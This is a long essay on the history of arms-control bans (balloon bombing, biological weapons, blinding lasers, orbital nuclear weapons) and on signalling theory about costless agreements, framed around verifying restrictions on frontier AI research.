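Research is even harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an amount of hardware Scher considers effectively undetectable. But promising ideas often fail at larger scales, so researchers still need bigger, more visible experiments to test them. Scher lists 28 ways to check for banned research, including whistleblowers and automated code reviews, but is uncertain how well states could verify such a ban.

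A limit on the largest training runs therefore resembles the limits on battleships, while a ban on research is more like the ban on biological weapons. Inspections would also have to protect secrets, since the same data centre may serve many companies and perhaps the armed forces. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that careful preparation could make this problem as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. Under New START, for example, inspectors counted a missile's warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. Scher suggests that automated reviewers could similarly read an AI company's code and report only possible violations.

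The checks might not need to be very good. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be self-defeating, and that states could control its development without an ideal balance between transparency and security. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a modest chance of detection might deter a government that expected to lose from such a race, because it would have little temptation to cheat, but a government that expected to win would need much closer watching.

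## What happens when the cost of a ban changes or was misjudged?

A banned weapon can become more useful militarily as technology improves, or planners may have misjudged its usefulness from the start. One signatory may have wanted the weapon all along while the other did not. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons lapsed as aircraft improved, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers appears to have held. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit held for decades but is now in doubt.

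### Bombs from balloons

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban applied only to wars between states that had joined it, and stopped applying if a state that had not joined entered the war (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*).

An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, proposed the five-year limit. He argued that nobody could steer a balloon or aim from it, so its few bombs would fall uselessly on soldiers and civilians alike. But he did not want to give up better aircraft that might one day strike accurately and shorten wars. The delegates therefore limited the ban to roughly the period in which they expected the weapon to be useless.

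Russia and Japan, which had both joined the ban, fought each other in 1904 and 1905 without bombing from the air. Their compliance is poor evidence that the ban restrained them, since neither had an aircraft worth using as a bomber.

The ban expired in September 1905. By the second conference in 1907, France and Germany had steerable airships. According to the Red Cross introduction reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, this progress made many states, especially the great powers, more reserved about the ban. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign or ratify the renewed declaration. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it.

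Britain had refused to join the ban in 1899. It probably changed its mind because aircraft threatened an island that relied on its navy for protection. Advances in aviation therefore made the ban more attractive to Britain and less attractive to France.

The 1907 declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force, but it has had little effect. Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911, and in 1914 the declaration did not bind Britain in its war with Germany because Germany had not joined it. An attempt in 1907 to ban air attack permanently led states only to add the words "by whatever means" to an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns, so that it would also cover attacks from the air.

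### Germs that one side wanted

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Germs were hard to use in battle because they took days to make soldiers ill and depended on the wind. The United States could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used them.

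*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, reports, however, that secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. The review argues that Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message that the weapons had little military use. American planners may have feared that poorer states would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Nixon was also facing criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and his decision allowed that use to continue.

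Germ weapons were effective, but Washington thought it could give them up without much military loss because it had nuclear weapons. If the review is right, the public statements that germ weapons were useless are poor evidence of what planners believed. The Biological Weapons Convention itself still required almost no further military sacrifice from the United States, which had renounced the weapons more than two years before the treaty opened for signature in 1972.

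The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It provides for no inspections, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

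Moscow also had nuclear weapons, so the American reasoning should have applied there too. One explanation is that the military value of germs was rising. Scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms in the early 1970s, and some of them persuaded Soviet leaders that this would produce better weapons. Another is that some Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped.

Whether inspections would have helped depends on Moscow's main reason for wanting the weapons. If it wanted them only because it suspected Washington of keeping them, inspections might have reassured it. If it wanted them regardless, it would probably have refused to sign a treaty with good inspections, and there would have been a Soviet programme and no convention.

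The United States had given up its own weapons before the convention, so the cheating harmed it only if the convention had led it to neglect its defences or intelligence. Koch and colleagues are generally sceptical of arms control, but they cite the convention as an example of an agreement that may still be valuable because it sets a norm, even though states cannot verify it and will inevitably violate it.

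### Lasers that blind

A laser can permanently damage the eyes of a soldier hundreds of metres away. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later talks, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few interested states objected and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. Opponents also argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one.

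By 1995 blinding laser weapons were close to being sold. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. The most advanced, the Laser Countermeasure System, fitted on an M-16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy sights, but a 1994 Army legal review showed it could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes.

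In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose a new treaty on blinding lasers outright. Pressure from campaigners and members of Congress led the Pentagon to review its policy, and on 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. On 5 October the Pentagon told the Army to stop the laser rifle programme. Delegates in Vienna agreed the wording of the ban the same day and formally adopted it on 13 October.

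The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Army had already spent $23 million on the rifle and planned to spend another $17 million. A Pentagon spokesman said that the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. This would mean that the United States gave up nothing militarily by accepting the ban, but he said it after the Pentagon had cancelled the weapon. The Pentagon also said that Deputy Defense Secretary John White had found the programme incompatible with the new policy. The Army had hoped to begin full production that summer, so at least one service wanted the rifle. The ban therefore seems to have required the United States to make a small military sacrifice.

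The protocol prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. This is stricter than the 1980 ban on undetectable fragments, which covers only weapons whose primary effect is to injure with such fragments. The protocol also forbids states to transfer blinding lasers to anyone, but states can still develop, produce and store them. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

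Armies also kept the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide weapons, and the protocol does not cover people these lasers blind by accident. It makes the same exception for lasers aimed at optical equipment, which could be a large loophole because a laser passes through binoculars into the eyes of the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone in this way is deliberate and therefore still illegal.

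Dazzling lasers, which impair sight only temporarily, also remained lawful. They are hard to distinguish from the banned kind because a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding programmes but appeared to be modifying others, including Saber 203, for use as dazzlers. It also quoted a 1996 American intelligence report that Russia led the world in developing blinding lasers.

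Even so, the ban seems to have worked better than its text suggests. Doswald-Beck found in 1996 that states were following the ban's general aim instead of exploiting the exception for optics, and that Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its laser from sale. No army is known to have made permanently blinding lasers a standard weapon since then.

### A new use for a bomb in orbit

The planners who dismissed orbital bombs in the 1950s and 1960s were thinking mainly about attacking targets on the ground. In early 2024, American officials alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit.

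Satellites in low orbit have become a much more valuable target. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a report on weapons for use in low Earth orbit, explains that the Soviet Union, like Russia today, planned to destroy American satellites at the start of a nuclear war. It then needed to hit only a fairly small number of early-warning satellites, which it could do with conventional weapons. Now there are more than 13,000 satellites in low orbit (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, 2026). Shooting them down one at a time would be hopeless, but experts cited in Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) estimate that one nuclear explosion could disable a third of them within hours or days. It would also hurt Western armed forces more than Russia's, which depend less on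 satellites.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution (Kuramitsu 2024, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*). The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a country that was following the rules would object.

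The veto is suspicious, but it does not prove that Russia meant to break the treaty. The treaty forbids only placing such weapons in space, but Arab News' *Russia vetoes a UN resolution* (2024) reports that the draft also called on states not to develop them and to accept the need for verification. Russia proposed its own resolution against all weapons in space, which failed in May with seven votes for and seven against.

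The dispute became more urgent in late 2026. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency published its assessment that Russia was developing a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon. On 23 November three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a satellite, called Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. According to the reports, the completed satellite had been stored near Moscow for several years, and Russia could launch it within 60 days of the warnings, made in early November.

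It is hard to tell how confident the intelligence services were. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that the German stories variously say Russia could launch, apparently plans to launch, or is assumed to intend to launch. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Newsweek he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit. Russia denies the allegation and calls it propaganda.

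If the reports are right, Russia has built the weapon but has not yet broken the treaty, and would break it by launching the satellite. Russia may have kept the satellite in storage for years because the ban made it hesitate, but it might also have been saving the satellite for a crisis, as it would have done without a treaty.

The new purpose also makes the ban harder to check. Threatening targets on Earth would have taken many bombs, which a state could hardly have hidden. A single satellite might be enough to attack other satellites, and it is much harder to tell from the ground what it carries. The United States suspects that the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553, launched in February 2022, is connected to the programme. Russia says the satellite tests equipment under radiation.

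### Why some bans last

| Ban | Duration | Checks in the agreement | What states could still use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Five years | None | Artillery | Lapsed when aircraft improved |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Unlimited | Complaints to the Security Council | Nuclear weapons | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Unlimited | None | Dazzlers, targeting lasers, ordinary weapons | Appears to have held |
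| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Unlimited | No inspections in orbit | Missiles, non-nuclear anti-satellite weapons | In doubt since 2024 |

The balloon ban suggests that a short term is dangerous, because states could abandon the ban by waiting for it to expire. Jacobson notes a similar pattern between the world wars, when the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had time limits and lapsed, while the 1925 protocol against poison gas had no limit and endured. But states tend to insist on a short term when they expect to want the weapon later, so the expiry date may have reflected weak commitment more than it caused the ban to fail. A permanent ban does at least force a state that changes its mind to withdraw openly or cheat.

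Neither the germ ban nor the laser ban had inspections, so verification does not explain the difference between them. Koch and colleagues, who studied four cases of cheating, conclude that the most important factor may be how much more the violator wants to cheat than others want to stop it. They admit that their sample is skewed because it includes only violations. But their conclusion fits the Soviet germ programme, and it suggests that a ban without inspections is fragile if even one signatory wants the weapon badly.

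Good substitutes make a ban easier to keep. A soldier with a rifle gains little from a laser that blinds, and the protocol banning blinding lasers left armies every other use of lasers. Russia's alternatives to a nuclear weapon in orbit are less satisfactory. *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* (Li, 2026) describes a Russian satellite moving towards a commercial one that supports Ukraine. A satellite used as a weapon in this way can't destroy a whole network at once. Even a good substitute does not always remove the temptation to break a ban. The Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons and still built germ weapons.

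Stigma, the disgust that people feel at a weapon, seems to have helped the ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross encouraged it with a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Stigma did not stop the Soviet programme, but it gave Moscow a reason to hide the work, which made it harder for other countries to respond. Bombing soldiers from the air carried much less stigma than blinding them, and the 1907 conference could agree on a lasting rule only for undefended towns.

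### Is it easier to ban a weapon early?

Supporters of early bans argue that states should prohibit a weapon before anyone has built it, trained with it and found a use for it. At that stage no factory or branch of the armed forces depends on it, and governments may not know which of them will benefit from it.

Suppose a new weapon will give either Arden or Belmar, the two invented rivals, a 10-point gain and the other a 10-point loss. Each has an even chance of coming out ahead, and each would spend 2 points on development. Before the research begins, each expects to lose 2 points on average, so both should prefer a ban. Once Arden learns that it is ahead, it expects to gain 8 points by continuing and has no reason to sign.

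This argument explains why an early ban may be easier to sign, but not why states would keep it. If Arden discovers its lead after signing, it can still gain the same 8 points by leaving or cheating. Soviet leaders were in roughly this position when genetics made germ weapons look more promising.

Uncertainty can also make governments more cautious about what they agree to. In 1899 they didn't know what aircraft would become, so they accepted a ban for only five years. A state that expects to lead in a new technology has even more reason to wait before agreeing to a ban.

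The laser talks suggest that governments may also ignore a proposed ban if it comes too early. Sweden's proposals met with indifference in 1986 and 1987, and most governments took the problem seriously only when Chinese and American weapons were about to go on sale. Doswald-Beck thinks these weapons helped the campaign, because they proved that blinding lasers were real and would spread quickly. The Pentagon said it hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. The United States had a lead, but could see that the lead might be brief and that its own soldiers would soon be targets.

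## Can an agreement that costs nothing reveal an adversary's intentions?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Because it could cheat without being detected, it gave up very little by signing, and nobody in Washington could have told its intentions from the signature.

Governments still hope to learn something about a rival's intentions from what it will sign. To see when they can, suppose that every state is either trustworthy or hostile. When its rival holds back, a trustworthy state prefers to hold back too, while a hostile state prefers to take advantage. Each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's.

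If a ban takes nothing away from either a hostile state or a benign one, both can sign it and comply. The hostile state has an extra reason to sign, because a rival that thinks better of it may lower its guard. The standard view, which Yarhi-Milo sets out in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), is that observers should therefore ignore cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether they are true or false.

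### How much should a signature change a rival's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an exact answer. Suppose Belmar thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Arden is trustworthy. If Arden signs a ban, Belmar's new estimate should be

0.4*a* ÷ (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)

where *a* is the chance that a trustworthy state would sign and *b* is the chance that a hostile one would. Here are three invented cases:

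| | Trustworthy states that sign | Hostile states that sign | Belmar's estimate if Arden signs | Belmar's estimate if Arden refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ban that everyone signs | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | Nobody refuses |
| Ban with a real cost | 100% | 50% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Free ban that a few states refuse | 95% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.14 |

In the first case, Belmar learns nothing from a signature. In the second, the sacrifice required deters half the hostile states from signing, so a signature is fairly good evidence that a state isn't hostile.

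In the third case, out of 1,000 states like Arden, 400 would be trustworthy and 600 hostile. Of these, 380 trustworthy and 480 hostile states sign, so 44 per cent of the signatories are trustworthy. Only 20 trustworthy states refuse, compared with 120 hostile ones, so 14 per cent of the refusers are trustworthy. Belmar learns little from a signature because most states of both kinds sign, but it learns much more from a refusal because hostile states refuse four times as often as trustworthy ones.

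Belmar can therefore learn more about Arden by offering a ban that requires no military sacrifice than the ban's content would suggest, but mostly if Arden refuses. Belmar also can't expect the offer to make it more trusting on average. In the third case, its estimate has an 86 per cent chance of rising slightly and a 14 per cent chance of falling a long way, so the average stays at 0.4.

### Signals that a hostile state would not copy

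A costly signal reveals a state's intentions because its cost would deter a state with other intentions. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money at the outset that they cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down, such as anger from voters who heard their commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

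Fearon's examples mainly concern threats, but his reasoning also applies to promises of restraint. A navy that scraps a half-built battleship sinks a cost. A president who promises voters never to put a bomb in orbit ties the government's hands.

Tied hands are especially relevant to bans that require no military sacrifice, because a commitment of this kind does not burden a state that intends to keep it. A hostile state that has no use for a weapon today, but expects to want it in ten years, might refuse a ban that a trustworthy state would sign if it expects severe penalties for breaking it. The ban can separate the two states in this way only if the hostile one expects others to catch and punish it. Soviet leaders in 1972 faced no inspectors and no free press at home.

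One act can be costly in both ways. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilising its army whether or not war follows, but mobilising also improves its chances of winning, which makes it more willing to fight. Bluffing becomes possible again once a model includes both effects. Dismantling a missile factory similarly wastes the money spent on it and makes it harder to resume production. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that scholars had often confused signals with commitments. A signal reveals what a state already meant to do, whereas a commitment changes what it will do, and a treaty may do either.

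A ban that takes away no capability can also signal a state's intentions through its other terms, such as inspections. A state with something to hide has more to fear from inspectors, so agreeing to admit them can be informative. But a state with no banned weapons may have other secrets to protect, which is why Iraq's obstruction of inspectors misled American officials.

### How large should a concession be?

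The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how large a concession should be to build trust between two states. It has to be large enough that a hostile state would not make it just to appear trustworthy, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk making it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's model and tests it in a laboratory.

Two states meet twice. Each time, both decide at once whether to cooperate or compete, and before the second meeting each sees what the other did in the first. The payoffs for one meeting are:

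| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other competes | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each state again thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the other is trustworthy. If they met only once, a trustworthy state would compete, because it would expect 0.2 from cooperating (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1) and 0.4 from competing (0.4 × 1). It would cooperate only if it put the chance at 0.5 or more. In the earlier example, the costly ban raised Belmar's estimate to 0.57, which would be enough, but the free ban raised it only to 0.44.

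The first meeting gives the two states a chance to build that trust. Its payoffs are multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake compared with the second meeting. A hostile state gives up α by cooperating in the first meeting, whatever the other does. If cooperating convinces the other state that it is trustworthy, it can exploit that trust in the second meeting and gain 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. It will therefore try this deception if α is less than 0.8.

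A trustworthy state also takes a risk by cooperating first. Compared with competing, it gains α if the other state is trustworthy and loses α if the other is hostile, an expected loss of 0.2α. In return it gets a 0.4 chance of a second meeting in which both cooperate, and that chance is again worth 0.8. It will take the risk as long as α is less than 4.

With these numbers, a first step between 0.8 and 4 times as important as the second separates the two types completely. If the initial chance is only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25, but it never disappears. Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can always reassure each other if they choose the right first step, however suspicious they are at first.

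If a ban requires no military sacrifice (α = 0), a hostile state loses nothing by joining and might benefit if its rival becomes less careful. Making a ban easier to accept therefore makes it less useful as a test of intentions.

The model also assumes that each side knows what the other gives up by making a concession. Real governments often don't. If Arden has secretly decided that a missile is useless, it can offer to give the missile up and let Belmar believe this is a sacrifice. Belmar needs to know what Arden's planners thought of the missile before it can tell how much it can learn from the offer.

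### When can words alone inform?

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey some of the truth when the speaker and listener have partly shared interests, even if lying carries no penalty. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarises their result as showing that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose Arden has discovered how dangerous a new rocket fuel is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Belmar uses the same fuel, and an accident on either side could start a war. Belmar wants its level of precautions to match the danger, while Arden wants them to be 0.1 higher. If Belmar believed any number it heard, Arden would exaggerate, so exact reports are not credible. But Arden can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3.

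To see why, suppose every level of danger from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If Arden reports that the danger is below 0.3, Belmar sets its precautions at 0.15, the middle of that range. If Arden reports that it is above 0.3, Belmar sets them at 0.65, the middle of the upper range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, Arden would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Arden therefore prefers the lower response when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If Arden wanted precautions to exceed the danger by 0.25 or more, no report would be credible.

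Rivals meet this condition on some subjects. Both want to avoid accidents, so they may believe each other's rough warnings about a common danger. But they don't meet it on whether one of them is hostile, because hostile and trustworthy states both want their rivals to think they are trustworthy.

Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) gives a different reason to tell the truth. A state caught bluffing over a minor dispute will find it harder to convince others when something vital is at stake. To protect its reputation for honesty, a state may therefore admit that it doesn't care much about a minor dispute. This works only if states expect to deal with each other again and discover lies soon enough for the liar to suffer.

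The superpowers dealt with each other constantly, but the Soviet germ programme shows that they did not always discover lies quickly. When a ban requires no military sacrifice, keeping it also proves little about a state's honesty, because the state was never tempted to break it.

Trager's work concerns statements that could provoke the listener. A state that hears a threat may strike first, change its alliances or try to drain the other side's resources. Making a threat is therefore risky even when it is only words, and a state that cares little about the issue is less likely to take the risk. This reasoning applies only if the listener can respond in a way that hurts the speaker. A rival has no reason to respond this way when a state signs a ban that requires no military sacrifice, but it might well do so when a state refuses one.

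### What does a refusal reveal?

The percentages in the third case depend on the assumption that trustworthy states rarely refuse a ban that would not weaken them militarily, but such states can have several innocent reasons to refuse. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that when a government seems eager for arms control, its rival may demand concessions on other disputes. Russian officials may want to save nuclear talks as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. The more Americans stress the value of a hotline with Beijing, the more China can show its resolve by not answering.

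These reasons apply to both types, so they make a refusal less informative. Suppose they lead 30 per cent of trustworthy states and 40 per cent of hostile ones to refuse. A refusal then only lowers Belmar's estimate from 0.4 to 0.33.

A refusal could even suggest that a state is trustworthy. A government that takes its promises seriously may reject a vague text because it can't be sure of complying, while a government that expects to cheat doesn't have that worry. If 20 per cent of trustworthy states and only 5 per cent of hostile ones refused for this reason, a refusal would raise Belmar's estimate to 0.73. Dodge's complaint that the United States honours even the spirit of its treaties while its adversaries ignore theirs implies something like this pattern.

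A state's refusal to accept a ban can mislead its rivals about its intentions. The United States was at first reluctant to accept a separate ban on orbital bombs, but a Soviet official who inferred from this that it had a secret programme would have been wrong.

Russia's 2024 veto of a UN resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is stronger evidence of its intentions, because Russia had already accepted that ban in the Outer Space Treaty and would have given up almost nothing by repeating it. But the draft went further than the treaty, so Russia could object to something new. A government that wants to learn from a rival's answer, on orbital weapons or AI, should propose the narrowest text it can, because each extra demand gives an honest state another reason to refuse.

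### Do people respond to cheap and costly signals as the theory predicts?

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. A computer paired the players at random and told each player their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes of the first meeting ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After the first meeting, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

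Low-stakes cooperation was a weak signal of trustworthiness, as the model predicts. When α, which sets the stakes, was 0.2, trustworthy players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals, compared with nearly 85 per cent when α was 2. Players' trust in a partner who cooperated also rose more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes.

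But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Even at the best level of stakes, just over 40 per cent of these pairs cooperated in the second meeting. When players knew that two thirds of partners were trustworthy, the figure peaked at 54 per cent. Many players were too pessimistic and lost money by competing when they should have cooperated. Low initial trust also remained an obstacle, contrary to Kydd's conclusion that the right first step can overcome it. The students may have reasoned less carefully than officials would, but they also faced a much simpler problem.

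Experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) suggest that adding a small cost to a free agreement may not make it more credible. Quek adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs are expenses that a state commits itself to paying later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the state can recover them by doing what it promised, as with a deposit. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, participants found a signal more credible than a free one only when its cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low.

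People also disagree about what the same costly signal means. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who changed their beliefs most were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

### Did leaders change their minds?

Yarhi-Milo looked for the same process in government archives. The study uses more than 30,000 documents, as well as interviews, to trace how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's long-term aims, and how the British judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. If signing a treaty is itself informative, leaders' beliefs should change when it is signed, but if only military strength matters to them, their beliefs should change when the weapons are eliminated.

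The 1979 SALT II treaty reassured hardly anyone. Yarhi-Milo classes it as a costly Soviet action, but its limits largely fitted what both sides already planned to build, so signalling theory would predict little reassurance. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had decided by early 1979 that Moscow was following an expansionist "grand design", and still thought so that autumn. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw Soviet leaders as opportunists both before and after the treaty. Carter came home from the signing impressed by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, but changed his mind six months later when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

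The INF Treaty of 1987 had more effect, as we would expect from a treaty that made Moscow destroy modern missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's acceptance of the American proposal, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the political reforms of 1988 all helped change President Reagan's view of Soviet aims. But Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until late 1987, denied that either the treaty or the withdrawal showed a change in those aims. American intelligence agencies, which judged intentions mainly by counting weapons, did not revise their estimates until mid-1989.

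Reagan also learned from things that required little of Moscow. He cited his friendly private meetings with Gorbachev, and was impressed when the Soviet Union began letting out people whose names he had handed over. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, also relied on personal impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Yarhi-Milo concludes that leaders do not discount costless communication as the theory says they should, especially when it is vivid and personal.

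The signals that were easy to send may still have been unreliable. Yarhi-Milo does not test whether leaders judged their adversaries correctly, and Chamberlain was disastrously wrong. The observers in all three cases were also Western democracies, because other governments' archives are too thin.

None of the three periods provides a clean test of a ban that requires no military sacrifice, but one British diplomat judged Germany's intentions by an agreement that at first barely constrained it. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, far more than Germany had at the time. In July 1937 the ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain "unless and until" it went back on the agreement. If it did, he thought, its ultimate intentions would be "quite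 certain".

Henderson was right that breaking the agreement would be a bad sign, but wrong to take comfort from Germany's compliance, because a Germany planning a war could keep the agreement for years while its shipyards caught up. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, about six weeks after German troops marched into Prague and Chamberlain stopped believing Hitler's assurances.

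## Can a costless agreement change what states do later?

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement at first restricted Germany little, but Hitler renounced it three months after he approved a plan for a much larger fleet. Sceptics would expect most costless agreements to end this way, because a state that gave up nothing by signing has no obvious reason to stay once the agreement constrains it.

But by then the agreement may have made the weapon harder to choose. Suppose Arden, the invented state from earlier sections, had no use for a dust torpedo when it signed a ban, and decides ten years later that the torpedo would be worth 3 points. If Arden would now lose 4 points by breaking or leaving the ban, it will go without the torpedo. If the torpedo would be worth 10 points, Arden will build it. An agreement that required no sacrifice at signing can therefore change a state's later decision only if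 the state would lose more by breaking or leaving it than it would gain from the weapon, and only if the agreement helped cause that loss.

### Definitions, lawyers and the price of leaving

An agreed definition of a violation makes it easier for states to act together against a violator. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, argues that existing arms control treaties were essential to building the will to impose harsh terms on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had promised never to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so other governments could treat its secret nuclear programme as a breach of that promise. But Iraq had also just lost a war, which is probably the main reason it had to admit inspectors. Governments that agree on what counts as a violation may also not care enough to respond. Roberts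 adds that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern states showed little in North Korea's.

Treaties can also give officials and legislators a way to hold a later government to an earlier one's promise. The 1972 ABM Treaty required little immediate sacrifice from the United States. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted missile defences based in space, announced a new interpretation of the treaty that would let it test them. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the records of the negotiations and the Senate's 1972 debate, and argued that the Senate had approved a stricter treaty. In 1987 Congress restricted money for tests that would break the stricter reading, and the administration kept its tests within that reading. The treaty gave the project's opponents a legal argument, but many of them disliked the project anyway, and much of the technology was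 not ready to test.

This protection depends on who holds office. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that when a country's executive shifted to the left or right, its likelihood of keeping commitments to open capital markets changed. The ABM Treaty ended this way. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave, and gave the six months' notice the treaty required. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but signed a new arms treaty with Bush the following May. At the time, the United States seems to have faced very few consequences for leaving.

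A weaker state may have to pay much more. The Washington think tank CSIS considers the case of a government that inherits membership of the NPT and regrets it, in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. To pursue a bomb openly, that government would have to expel international inspectors, which would reveal its plans to powerful countries that might respond with sanctions or force. Only North Korea has withdrawn, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

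### The Antarctic Treaty

States can also get used to inspecting and consulting each other while the stakes are low. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is the best case for studying this, because it combined a ban that required little military sacrifice with very strong inspection rights.

In the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, recognised no other state's claims, and reserved the right to make their own. Twelve states ran research there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific project. President Eisenhower then invited the other eleven to negotiate, and all twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959.

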